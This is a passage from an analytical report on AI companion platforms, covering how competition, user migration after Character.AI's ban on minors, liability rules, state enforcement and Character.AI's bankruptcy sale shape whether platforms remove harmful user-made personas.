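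American officials disagree about how far payment firms should go. In August 2025 a group of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others about deepfakes. In March 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson (2026) warned Stripe that refusing customers in ways that conflict with its own terms could break the law. Ferguson was mainly concerned about political and religious discrimination, so a processor could still drop a platform that hosts illegal personas. But the warning gives processors a reason to hesitate before dropping a platform over lawful fiction.

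These objections are much weaker when a gatekeeper asks a platform to remove personas that break the platform's own rules. Creators agreed to those rules, and the platform can check each persona against them. A regulator or campaigner who complains to a gatekeeper should therefore name the personas and the rules they break, because a general complaint about "adult content" is more likely to lead to mass removals.

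Platforms can also avoid gatekeepers. An app removed from a store can continue as a website, and users can leave for a laxer service, a trend that the lawyer Meetali Jain described to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as "a race to the bottom". Cryptocurrency can help platforms avoid the card networks' adult-content rules, even when customers pay by card. On MyPeach.AI, a sexting site, a customer's card payment buys stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of a currency), which then go to the company, and the customer may not notice. CoinDesk (2024) gives fees of 3–5% for buying cryptocurrency by card and 10–15% for adult purchases, so a $10 payment would cost 30 to 50 cents in fees instead of $1 to $1.50. A card network that noticed the arrangement could still block it.

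## How competition and user migration change enforcement

A laxer service can affect a platform's decisions before any users move to it, because it raises s, the share of engagement that leaves with a persona. Without close rivals, most users of a removed persona choose another one on the platform or give up, but a rival with similar personas gives them somewhere else to go.

Suppose that, without a rival service, removing the jealous-boyfriend persona would lose the platform only 3% of the persona's engagement. At $1.70 a month per user, the value investors once placed on users, that engagement is worth $408 a month. This is less than the expected penalty of $500, so the platform removes the persona. If a similar service would attract another 7%, the platform would lose engagement worth $1,360 a month, which is more than the penalty, so it keeps the persona.

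Rivals can also reduce v, for example by offering more free messages, which the platform then has to match. If v falls to 60 cents, the 10% is worth $480 a month and the platform again chooses to remove the persona. Competition therefore strengthens the case for leaving a persona up only when competition increases s × v. If the persona's users already cost more than they bring in, a rival that would take them gives the platform another reason to remove the persona.

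### Two platforms competing for users

*User-generated content, strategic moderation, and advertising* (2020), an earlier version of Madio and Quinn's work on brand safety, adds a second platform to their model. Advertisers can buy space on both platforms, but each user joins just one. The parameter τ measures how strongly users prefer one platform for reasons unrelated to moderation. When τ is small, a slight difference in moderation or advertising makes many users switch.

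Users in this model dislike moderation on average, so a platform can attract them by removing less content or showing fewer adverts. As τ falls and competition intensifies, both platforms remove less unsafe content, however much moderation costs. If moderation is cheap, they also offer advertisers a discount to make up for the extra risk. If it is expensive, they have little moderation left to cut, so they raise advert prices, which drives out some advertisers, and users see fewer adverts.

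Both platforms make the same changes, so each keeps half the market but hosts more unsafe content than before. Madio and Quinn warn that policies meant to increase competition, such as making it easier for people to move their data to another platform, could reduce moderation unless other rules accompany them.

The result depends on users disliking moderation. The researchers also assume that everyone joins one of the two platforms, so a user who leaves over strict rules always goes to the rival. Some users probably quit companion platforms altogether. The platform loses the same engagement either way, but a regulator should care a great deal about whether users quit or switch.

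Tumblr, a blogging site, lost nearly 30% of its traffic after it banned pornography in late 2018 to make the site safer for advertisers. Removing one persona would reduce a platform's traffic far less than banning a whole category of content. YouTube's strict rules on cannabis and firearms also led to new specialist sites, including TheWeedTube and Full30. Neither example shows how much harmful material people saw in total afterwards.

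### Competing for the same hours

Rivals may also make their services harder to leave. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) study platforms that choose how addictive to be. Users then decide which platforms to join and how to divide their attention among them. A more addictive platform is less worthwhile to join, but each extra minute on it is more tempting. The jealous boyfriend fits this description because its threats make the relationship worse but also make the user stay longer.

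Competition has two opposing effects in the model. Users with alternatives can more easily refuse to join an addictive platform, which encourages restraint. But a platform can take attention from its rivals by becoming more addictive. This second effect matters more when users have no spare time left.

One formula that fits Ichihashi and Kim's assumptions gives a user who spends a hours on a platform with addictiveness d this benefit:

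u(a, d) = 1 − e^−(a − d)

For each of two cases, the table compares one platform with two. In the first case, the user has two hours to spend and gives up almost nothing by spending them. In the second, there is no time limit, but spending t hours in total means giving up other activities worth t²/4 to the user.

| User's time | Number of platforms | Addictiveness of each | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
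| Two hours at most | One | 0 | 0.86 |
| Two hours at most | Two | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| No limit, rising cost | One | 0.75 | 0 |
| No limit, rising cost | Two | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, each platform chooses how addictive to be, a level written as d. With a two-hour limit on the user's time, a single platform gets both hours whatever it does, so it gains nothing by being addictive, and the model assumes that it then chooses what is best for the user. When two platforms share the two hours, each can take three minutes from the other by raising d by 0.1. They stop at 0.51 because the user would drop a platform that went any higher. With no limit, a single platform raises d until the user is barely willing to join, and a rival would make it choose a lower d.

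Teenagers who already chat until bedtime are probably closer to the two-hour case. An investigator could check this by seeing whether people who spend more time on one companion app spend less time on others. The model also assumes that users know how addictive a platform is before they join. A 14-year-old who doesn't know would join anyway, and the platform would have less reason to limit how addictive it is.

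A platform's incentive to make its product addictive also depends on how it charges. In the model, platforms that charge a fixed price regardless of time spent choose zero addictiveness. An unlimited companion subscription is close to this kind of pricing, and the platform saves on compute when subscribers chat less. A platform that charges people once they use up their free messages still profits from tempting them to send more.

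If it costs money to make a service more addictive, competing companies may make their services more addictive than is good for their own profits. They would all earn more if they all held back, but none wants to go first. A rule that applies to every platform could therefore benefit companies that would never adopt it alone.

### When competition could strengthen enforcement

A stricter platform can also attract users from its rivals. Suppose a platform removes a category of violating personas and loses the equivalent of 800 average users, but gains 1,000 from laxer services because those users or their parents want something safer. Then s is negative for that category, and the platform would gain from enforcing its rules even without a penalty.

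Competition for families can reward enforcement only if parents choose the app or can veto it, and know which platforms are safer. They rarely see the chats, and they may learn little from an app's age rating. Published audits that compare platforms would help. So far, no one has measured how many families choose a companion platform because it enforces its rules.

A dominant platform could enforce its rules more strictly because its users have nowhere similar to go. For the same reason, it loses few users by leaving harmful personas up, so the penalty for doing so matters more. Regulators and reporters tend to notice large platforms first, while small ones may escape attention altogether.

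### After Character.AI's ban on chats for under-18s

Character.AI's decision to stop open-ended chat for under-18s is the best recent test of what happens when one companion platform becomes stricter. When the company announced the ban on 29 October 2025, it limited minors to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit until the ban took effect on 25 November. It also promised an age-estimation system and new ways for teenagers to make videos and stories with characters, according to Fortune (2025).

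Character.AI's temporary limit resembles the "digital curfew" that Ichihashi and Kim examine. Reducing the time available to users can discourage platforms from becoming more addictive. But their curfew covers all of a user's time online, whereas a teenager who reached Character.AI's limit could keep chatting elsewhere.

Child safety advocates praised the ban, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes doubts about how the company would verify ages. Many teenagers were upset, and users posted many requests for alternatives on Reddit. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four developers of small platforms about the users who sought out those platforms.

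Dennis Colley launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026 and said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. HereHaven offers unlimited free messages and charges for longer replies, more personas and several chats with the same character.

Minh Luong ran OpenCharacter alone from London until an undisclosed buyer acquired it. He gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and said the site now had 100,000. Users could connect their own models, including ones without safeguards. Luong said most chats were romantic or sexual role-play and that users tended to be young, but the platform collected no data on their ages.

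Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and launched it in March 2026. He kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he could promote it. When the Bureau spoke to him, Seewa had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in recurring revenue, which at his prices of $12.49 and $24.99 means between four and eight subscribers. Seewa lists all its characters as over 18, but that does not show how old its users are.

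Rudolf Fancsiki's AICHIKI raised its declared minimum age from 13 to 16 and later required creators to present their characters as at least 16 too. But users can give a false age, and Fancsiki fears losing users, which gives a small site like his little reason to check.

The interviews are good evidence that laxer platforms recruited Character.AI's users, but they can't establish how many moved. The Bureau gives totals for only two of the four platforms, and some of OpenCharacter's users may have arrived before the ban. Harrison Dupré reports that state attorneys general counted 2.1 million minors' accounts on Character.AI. Even if all 100,400 users had been American minors from Character.AI, they would equal less than 5% of that count. Many of those accounts were probably inactive, so the share of active teenagers who moved could be higher.

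Teenagers may have gone to much larger services such as JanitorAI, lied about their age to stay on Character.AI, or stopped chatting with companions altogether. Traffic data doesn't show which of these happened either. Sherwood News cites estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic analytics company, that 52% of Character.AI's American web visitors were aged 18 to 24 in the months before the ban. Similarweb doesn't report on under-18s, and the figures leave out the mobile app.

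### What pornography laws did to browsing

Researchers have measured migration much more precisely for pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 American states have required these sites to verify users' ages. Pornhub and some other prominent sites responded by blocking everyone in those states, much as Chub AI left Australia. Other sites ignored the laws.

The working paper *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* tracks individuals' browsing before and after the restrictions. Of every 100 hours people had spent on top adult sites, about 50 had been on sites that never restricted access and could continue as before. Another 30 continued through VPNs, and 10 moved from compliant to noncompliant sites. Total time fell by roughly 10%.

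The restrictions therefore affected only about 50 of the 100 hours. Of those 50, 60% continued on the same sites through VPNs, 20% moved to laxer sites and 20% stopped. For Character.AI's ban, the nearest equivalent to using a VPN is giving a false age, so the company's age checks could matter more than its competitors do.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google Trends to study how the state laws affected searches. Over three months, searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48.1% and searches for VPN services rose by 23.6%, according to Reason.

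Those percentages don't mean that nearly all the lost users moved to the rival, because the two sites started with different numbers of searches. Suppose the compliant site had 100 searches and the noncompliant one had 40. The first would lose 51 searches and the second would gain 19, or 37% of the loss. Searches also don't measure how long people stay on a site. The browsing study is better evidence about leakage, the share of users who move to a laxer service.

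Both studies have limits as a guide to companion platforms. A video viewer can find something similar on another site within seconds, but a companion user may lose months of conversation by moving, so more of them might stay or quit instead. However, the pornography laws covered every site in a state, while Character.AI's ban applied to one company that had about a third of visits to the large public platforms. Teenagers could move to the others without breaking any rule that those platforms enforced.

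### Whether leakage cancels the benefit

Stricter enforcement reduces the harm on one platform, but total harm can still rise if enough users move to a worse one. Suppose half of a platform's replies are unsafe, and enforcement cuts this to a quarter. Users who leave go to a site where 80% of replies are unsafe, close to the worst rate that Wei and colleagues measured. If everyone still receives the same number of replies and the share who move is L, the overall unsafe share becomes:

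0.25 × (1 − L) + 0.80 × L = 0.25 + 0.55L

The unsafe share falls below the original 50% only when L, the share of users who leave, is less than 0.25 / 0.55, or about 45%. It is 36% if 20% of users leave and 58% if 60% leave. If users instead move to a site with the average unsafe rate of 65%, the break-even value of L rises to about 63%.

Some users stop chatting with companions and receive no unsafe replies at all. The table shows how many users could leave the stricter platform before total exposure rose, depending on how many of those who left quit for good:

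| Leavers who quit altogether | Share of users who can leave before exposure rises |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 37.5% or more | No limit |

If 37.5% of the users who leave quit altogether and the rest receive unsafe replies 80% of the time, average exposure among leavers stays at the original 50%. If more than that quit, enforcement reduces exposure even if everyone leaves. In the pornography study, about half of the time users stopped spending on compliant sites did not move to other sites, which is above the 37.5% threshold. If companion users behave the same way, leakage would not cancel the benefit.

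A ban does much less good when people evade it. Suppose minors responded to Character.AI's ban as people responded to the blocks on pornography sites. Of every 100 hours they had spent chatting, 60 would continue on the platform under false ages, with 50% of that time still unsafe. Another 20 would move to a site where 80% of the time is unsafe, and the last 20 would stop. Unsafe chat would fall only from 50 hours to 46. Stronger age checks would reduce it further unless most of the minors they caught moved to the worse site.

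The calculation also depends on how long people chat after they move. OpenCharacter's average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, while Character.AI's former chief executive reported 80 minutes for its users. Someone who moved and cut their chat time that much would see fewer unsafe replies overall, even at the 80% rate. But the heaviest users may be the ones who leave, and the top 1% on OpenCharacter spent three to four hours a day there. If people who leave chat 50% longer than before, break-even leakage drops from 45% to about 26%.

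Moving to a small site may expose a teenager's private life to a stranger, even if the replies are no less safe. Seewa told users that their conversations were encrypted, but Campo could see all of them, including the photos people uploaded.

A company may claim that enforcement would only push its users to worse platforms. An investigator can ask for evidence of this leakage, which the company has a reason to exaggerate because it loses engagement when users leave. The company's records would show how many people left, but not where they went or whether they stopped using companion apps altogether. To find out, a regulator could pay for a panel of volunteers like the one in the pornography study, with parents' consent for minors, and start recording their online activity before the rule changes.

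### Start-ups, large firms and one-person sites

A company's size and other products affect how much it fears rivals. A stand-alone start-up gets nearly all its income from its companions, so it has no other business to cover the losses when users leave. Character.AI blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for its bankruptcy in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but Koebler reports that, according to its filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. A struggling start-up may tolerate a popular persona that violates its rules to keep its audience or impress a buyer. It may also become stricter because it can't afford another lawsuit.

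Character.AI would have closed its platform if it had not found a suitable buyer. All its users would have had to switch platforms or quit, so a platform's failure can cause more migration than any safety rule. A regulator who wants strict platforms to survive therefore has reason to make laxer rivals face the same costs.

Large firms can fund companions from other income. Bot Mutiny summarises Koebler's argument that Meta and Google can subsidise AI products with advertising revenue. Someone who loses a favourite persona on Instagram will probably still open Instagram to see friends' posts, so s for the whole company is close to zero. A scandal over the persona could harm the company's main business. Both considerations favour enforcement, and Meta's decision to suspend teenagers' access to its companions in January 2026 is consistent with this. A firm that sees companions as its next big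 source of growth may still resist restrictions, as the New Mexico filings suggest.

A one-person site has very little revenue to protect. Seewa earned about 25 cents a month per user and had handled around 5,000 messages, which would have cost about $12 to answer even at ten times Character.AI's estimated compute cost. The site can make a small profit per user while a much larger rival loses money. But a single violating persona there may earn a few dollars a month at most, so a failure to enforce rules is more likely due to neglect than tolerance, unless the site's whole appeal is that it has no rules.

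Small sites affect the sector more by giving users somewhere else to go than by the number of users they host now. Closing one may do little if another developer can build a replacement in three weeks. Cristina López G, a former Graphika analyst who co-wrote its report on harmful chatbots, told the Bureau that "you don't eliminate demand" by banning sites. She said some users were teaching each other to build chatbots without safeguards.

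Starting a rival costs less than it used to because the technology is easier to obtain. Character.AI cut its costs by adapting open-weight models instead of building its own, and a newcomer can start from much the same models. A newcomer still lacks an audience. Luong found his first 10,000 users on Reddit and TikTok for very little money, which suggests that entry is cheap as long as those sites allow developers to recruit there. If Reddit and TikTok enforced their own advertising rules against companion sites that admit minors, reaching the same users would cost more.

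Loyalty can keep users on a platform even when rivals can enter the market cheaply. The buyer of Character.AI will take over adults' accounts, characters and chat histories so that people can continue their conversations, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Someone who has talked to one persona for a year loses that history by moving, unless they can export it. This keeps s low when a platform tightens its filters but leaves the persona in place. Loyalty protects the platform less when it deletes the persona, because the user no longer has a history to stay for and the persona's creator may upload a copy to a rival. Replika's users had nowhere to take their companions, yet their anger still pushed the company to restore erotic role-play for existing customers.

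Users loyal to a platform's characters and community are likely to accept another persona, while those who came for content the rules forbid are likely to look for it elsewhere. Comparing engagement after a copyright removal and after a safety removal can separate the two groups. If engagement falls by 5% after the copyright removal and 25% after the safety removal, users are following the forbidden content, and laxer sites that can launch cheaply will weaken enforcement. If both figures are near 5%, rivals pose little threat to the platform, and it can't reasonably use them as an excuse for weak enforcement.

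## Which liability rules change the platform's calculation

A law can raise the expected penalty for every platform in a country at once, so a company that enforces its rules has less reason to fear losing users to domestic rivals. In the keep-up condition, the law affects q, the chance of a penalty, and F, its size. If lawmakers set the penalty too high, platforms also delete personas that break no rule (over-removal), because deleting them is safer than arguing about them.

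### Five liability rules

Under immunity, courts dismiss claims against a platform over what its users post, so the legal part of q is close to zero. The company faces penalties only from advertisers, gatekeepers and bad publicity.

Under notice-and-removal, a platform becomes liable if it fails to remove a particular item after someone reports it. American copyright law works this way for user uploads, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The American immunity for user posts doesn't cover intellectual property, which helps explain why Character.AI deleted Harry Potter personas faster than it deleted personas of school shooters.

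Under this rule, a platform gains nothing by looking for violators that nobody has reported, and little by checking whether a complaint is correct, so a creator could get a rival's persona deleted with a false report.

Under negligence, a platform pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would. American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L:

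B < P × L

Reviewing a platform's 10,000 most used personas would cost about $60,000 by the earlier estimate. If the review had more than a 0.6% chance of preventing a $10 million harm, skipping it would be negligent. A company that does the review and keeps records can leave borderline personas up without much fear of liability.

Under strict product liability, a company pays for harm that a defect in its product causes, however careful it was. Many American courts decide whether a design is defective by comparing its risks with the cost of a safer one, which brings the rule close to negligence. But the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that strict liability, unlike negligence, gives a company a reason to consider how much of a risky activity it carries on, as well as how carefully it does so. A platform would therefore expect to pay more for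 every extra hour that people spend with a dangerous persona, even if a moderator had reviewed the persona.

A regulator can also fine a platform without waiting for anyone to be hurt or to sue.

| Rule | Chance of a penalty (q) | Size of the penalty (F) | Risk of over-removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Near zero | Lost business only | Low |
| Notice-and-removal | Near zero until the platform ignores a complaint | Damages | High for anything reported |
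| Negligence | Near zero for a careful platform | Damages, which grow with reach | Moderate if the standard is vague |
| Strict product liability | Above zero even for a careful platform | Damages, which grow with reach | High if the platform earns little from lawful personas |
| Regulatory fines | Depends on inspections | Set by the statute | Depends on how clear the rule is |

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that lawsuits work better than regulation when companies know more than regulators about the risks. Lawsuits also cost less to administer because they arise only after harm. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to sue.

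Companion platforms can read their users' chats and the regulator can't, which favours lawsuits over regulation. But parents may never see a conversation that harmed their child, and many platforms are too small to pay a large award, which favours regulation. Shavell concluded that societies often need both, and that seems right here.

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier argue that if the businesses using a platform can pay for the harm they cause, making them liable is enough. If they can't, holding the platform liable encourages it to screen them out. People who create personas are usually anonymous and rarely have much money, so the case for platform liability is strong.

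Hua and Spier also find that the best level of platform liability may be less than the full harm. One possible reason is that a platform weighs liability against its own profit and not the value to its users. Suppose a horror persona is worth $1,000 a month to the platform and $4,000 to its users, and causes $3,000 of expected harm. Deleting it would destroy $5,000 of value to prevent $3,000 of harm, but a platform that paid for all the harm would still delete it, because $3,000 is more than the $1,000 it earns. If the platform paid for 30% of the harm, or $900, it would keep the persona. It would still delete a persona that earned the same but caused $20,000 of harm, because it would have to pay $6,000.

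However, the discount would also save a persona that caused $3,000 of harm and that users hardly valued. Reduced liability therefore suits fiction that many adults enjoy and a few people react badly to, but not personas that sexualise children.

### Why flat fines spare popular personas

A flat fine is the same whether a persona has fifty users or fifty thousand. In the earlier example, using investors' valuation, the platform stood to lose 17 cents a month for each average user's worth of engagement. An expected fine of $500 a month for any violating persona would therefore lead the platform to remove the smaller ones and leave the jealous boyfriend up. The law would then have helped create the removal gap an auditor would find.

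Now suppose the expected penalty is 20 cents a month for each average user's worth of engagement. The platform would expect to pay $1,600 for the jealous boyfriend, compared with the $1,360 it gains, so it would remove the persona. It would also remove one ten times as popular. It would keep only personas with less engagement than about eight average users generate, because reviewing them costs more than the penalty.

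Damages usually grow with the number of users a persona reaches, but fines do so only if the statute counts each affected user as a violation. A large company-wide fine doesn't solve underenforcement by itself, since it is the same whichever persona triggered it.

A regulator can make a flat fine work like one that grows with reach by inspecting personas in proportion to their use. The jealous boyfriend receives about 20 million of the roughly 30 billion messages Character.AI's users would send each month. If a regulator drew 100 personas a month in proportion to their messages, it would have about a 6.5% chance of drawing this one, and a fine of $21,000 would be enough to make removal worthwhile for the platform. If it drew 100 at random from a catalogue of 100 million, the chance would be one in a million, and the fine would have to exceed $1.3 billion. Public chat counters make sampling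 by use fairly easy.

### Section 230 and generated replies

In the United States, the immunity rule comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information supplied by "another information content provider." But under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information is also a provider of it.

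Section 230 likely covers a platform for hosting a persona's name and description, because a user writes them. The replies probably have less protection. The company's model writes them, drawing on the persona creator's instructions, the messages of the person chatting and the company's training, so the company is at least partly responsible for the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

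A platform could answer that its model only does what users ask, much as a word processor does. That argument is much weaker when the model invents a licence number without being asked than when a user has coaxed it into writing a particular sentence.

American courts disagree about a third case, automated recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, which Section 230 didn't protect. Another appeals court had earlier reached the opposite result about Facebook.

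If courts follow this division, platforms will have more reason to filter a persona's replies or stop promoting it than to delete it. A popular persona that violates the rules could stay available by direct link for years at fairly low legal risk. An auditor should therefore consider that a platform that stops promoting a persona without deleting it may be responding to the law, not only trying to keep users.

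### The Garcia ruling and the family settlements

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son was the first major test of these rules on a companion platform. In its motion to dismiss, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chats, but it did not rely on Section 230. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case continue. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

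The judge allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the chats. She also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The ruling had a narrower effect than headlines suggested, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. The distinction between design and ideas also matters for personas that break the rules, since a plaintiff could more easily sue over missing age checks than over one persona's romantic script. The ruling therefore raised q more for the platform as a whole than for any particular persona.

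In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and several other families' suits. Settling spared the families a trial, but it left no verdict and no appeal ruling on whether chatbot replies are speech. Rival platforms also learned very little about F, because the terms are confidential and nobody outside the cases knows what the companies paid.

### State enforcement

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the day after news of the settlements. According to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*, the suit alleges breaches of the state's consumer protection and data privacy laws. The state doesn't need an injured child as a plaintiff, so Character.AI can't end this case by settling with one family.

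Kentucky's consumer protection law allows civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. The state's privacy law allows up to $7,500 per violation, but it took effect only a week before the suit, so it can cover little of the conduct.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If Character.AI's 2.1 million accounts held by American minors were distributed by state population, Kentucky would have about 28,000. At one violation per account, the maximum would be about $57 million. Counting one violation per misleading statement might reduce the total to a few thousand dollars. A state that wants the penalty to grow with the platform's reach should therefore argue for counting violations by user.

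Pennsylvania's medical board took a narrower approach on 1 May 2026, when it brought an action alleging that a Character.AI character had presented itself as a licensed medical doctor. This avoids most of the argument over whether fiction can be harmful, because the board only has to show that the character made a false claim about its licence. The penalties also don't need to be large to deter platforms. The therapist persona with 46 million interactions would have brought in about $8,000 over its lifetime, so a $10,000 fine would make it unprofitable if the board was sure to find it.

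Most states have warned companies or investigated them without suing. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). Such letters carry no direct penalty, but they make it harder for companies to plead ignorance later, which matters because several laws reserve their highest penalties for wilful conduct.

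Meta's August 2026 settlement is far larger than anything a companion platform could pay. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion over claims that its social media platforms are addictive and dangerous to children (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). It also agreed to "sweeping changes" to Instagram and Facebook (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026).

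The claims concerned social media feeds, so the sum is a poor guide to the cost of a violating persona. A litigator who wants to use the agreement in a case about Meta's AI characters would first need to check whether its definitions cover them. The settlement still shows how far a company can misjudge F. Meta's staff had expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam advertising. The later payment, over different conduct, could be 17 times as large, or about a tenth of the company's 2024 revenue.

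Meta (2026) announced the agreement and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, because teenagers move between dozens of apps. A company that has accepted a costly rule gains if its rivals must accept it too.

### Companion-chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts and referring them to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

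The penalty comes to about $450,000 a month, or 8.5% of Character.AI's peak monthly revenue, which gives a platform good reason to set up the protocol. But because the penalty doesn't change with the number of people who use a persona, the platform has no extra reason to review popular personas first.

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a published protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. For users they know to be minors, operators must also provide a reminder every three hours to take a break and take measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, they must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their crisis referrals.

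California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a breach sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The potential penalty grows with the number of users, but it may be too small to matter. If a tenth of the jealous-boyfriend persona's users live in California, about 2% of them would have to win $1,000 every year to offset the 17 cents a month per user that the platform gains by protecting engagement. Very few users are likely to sue over chats they chose to have, so SB 243 probably matters most through large claims for actual damages.

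The laws also don't require a platform to enforce its own rules. They cover only crisis protocols, reminders and material shown to minors. A platform could comply with both laws and still leave up the jealous boyfriend character, which threatens adults who try to end a chat.

SB 243's special duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, which gives the operator a reason not to find out. The law could have avoided this by extending those duties to users the operator should have known were minors.

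Federal law could change the platform's calculation. In October 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions and set fines of up to $100,000. The Colorado Attorney General has joined a coalition opposing another federal bill, the KIDS Act, and supports stronger protections for children. State officials tend to resist federal bills that would override their own laws, since a weak national standard can lower a platform's q.

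### How platforms answered regulators abroad

In response to transparency notices from Australia's online safety regulator, Chub AI left the country, Chai ended free access there, and Character.AI added age checks.

A company can compare what it earns in a country with the penalty it risks there. If 2% of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users were Australian, they would bring in about $1.3 million a year. The maximum penalty under Australia's codes is about US$35 million per breach, so the expected penalty would exceed that revenue if the yearly chance of a maximum penalty were above roughly 3.6%. Chub AI had no dedicated moderators and probably earned much less in Australia, so leaving the country made sense. Character.AI could keep its adult users there by adding age checks.

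Chai's decision to end free access also makes sense, because paying users are more likely to be adults and free users may cost more in compute than they bring in. Regulators should still check how such changes affect the catalogue, since none of the three responses required deleting a popular rule-breaking persona for adults in other countries.

In Britain, Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act can cover user-made chatbots. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ten percent of Character.AI's peak annual revenue would have been about $6.4 million, so the £18 million limit would apply. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which runs an AI companion service, over whether its age checks keep children away from pornography.

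Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025 after finding that Replika had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. The fine was nearly a quarter of Replika's estimated annual revenue, large enough to affect a company's plans, but the amount did not depend on what any companion said.

### When a company can't pay

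Large awards stop deterring a company once they exceed what it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If A is the value of its assets, the most it can lose is the smaller of F and A, and the keep-up condition becomes:

s × M × v + c > q × min(F, A)

Suppose the jealous boyfriend persona has a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of causing a $500 million award. The expected award is $5,000 a month, more than the $1,360 the persona is worth, so a company that could pay the award would remove the persona. A company with $50 million in assets has an expected loss of only $500 a month, even if the award is raised to $5 billion, so it would leave the persona up.

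Character.AI was in this position by October 2026. Its bankruptcy filing listed estimated assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). When investors valued the company at $1 billion, its owners had perhaps 10 to 20 times as much to lose as they did at the filing. The threat of a huge verdict therefore weakened as the company became more desperate for revenue.

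Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) finds that negligence can still lead a company to take precautions when its assets are too small for strict liability to do so. Suppose a platform could cause $200 million of harm but owns only $20 million. A yearly review of its popular personas costs $1.5 million and cuts the chance of the harm from 10% to 4%. Under strict liability, the review reduces the company's expected loss by 6% of $20 million, or $1.2 million. That is less than the review costs, so the company skips it. Under negligence, a company that does the review owes nothing if the harm occurs anyway. The review then saves it 10% of $20 million, or $2 million, so the company does it.

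This works only if courts can say clearly what counts as reasonable care. A statute could help, for example by requiring platforms to review each persona when it passes 100,000 interactions. Under these numbers, a company with less than $15 million in assets would still skip the review because it would have no incentive to do it.

Start-ups can also take risks that larger companies avoid. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) quotes a 2023 interview with Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI after leaving Google. He guessed that Google had not released a similar chatbot because of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain", and said that a start-up could move faster. A new company had almost nothing to lose, while Google had its search business.

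### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell its assets free and clear of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under such a sale, people with claims against the old company generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and can't pursue the buyer.

Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice listing what they wanted from any buyer. Bot Mutiny reports that the states had tried to agree similar terms with the company before it filed, without success. Several of the conditions would affect violating personas directly:

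- The buyer would remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys.
- It would restrict minors' open-ended chats and check ages by something better than a declared birthdate.
- It would maintain crisis safeguards and stop making misleading claims about safety.

Others concerned privacy, including a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale and a ban on using chats for training without valid consent.

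The company's standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the contract transferred the assets "as is" and excluded investigations by attorneys general from its definition of a material adverse effect, the test for serious trouble on the seller's side. A buyer would therefore have to accept the risk of state enforcement.

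Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that Smirks and Pangs, the leading bidder, was incorporated the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. According to Harrison Dupré, the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

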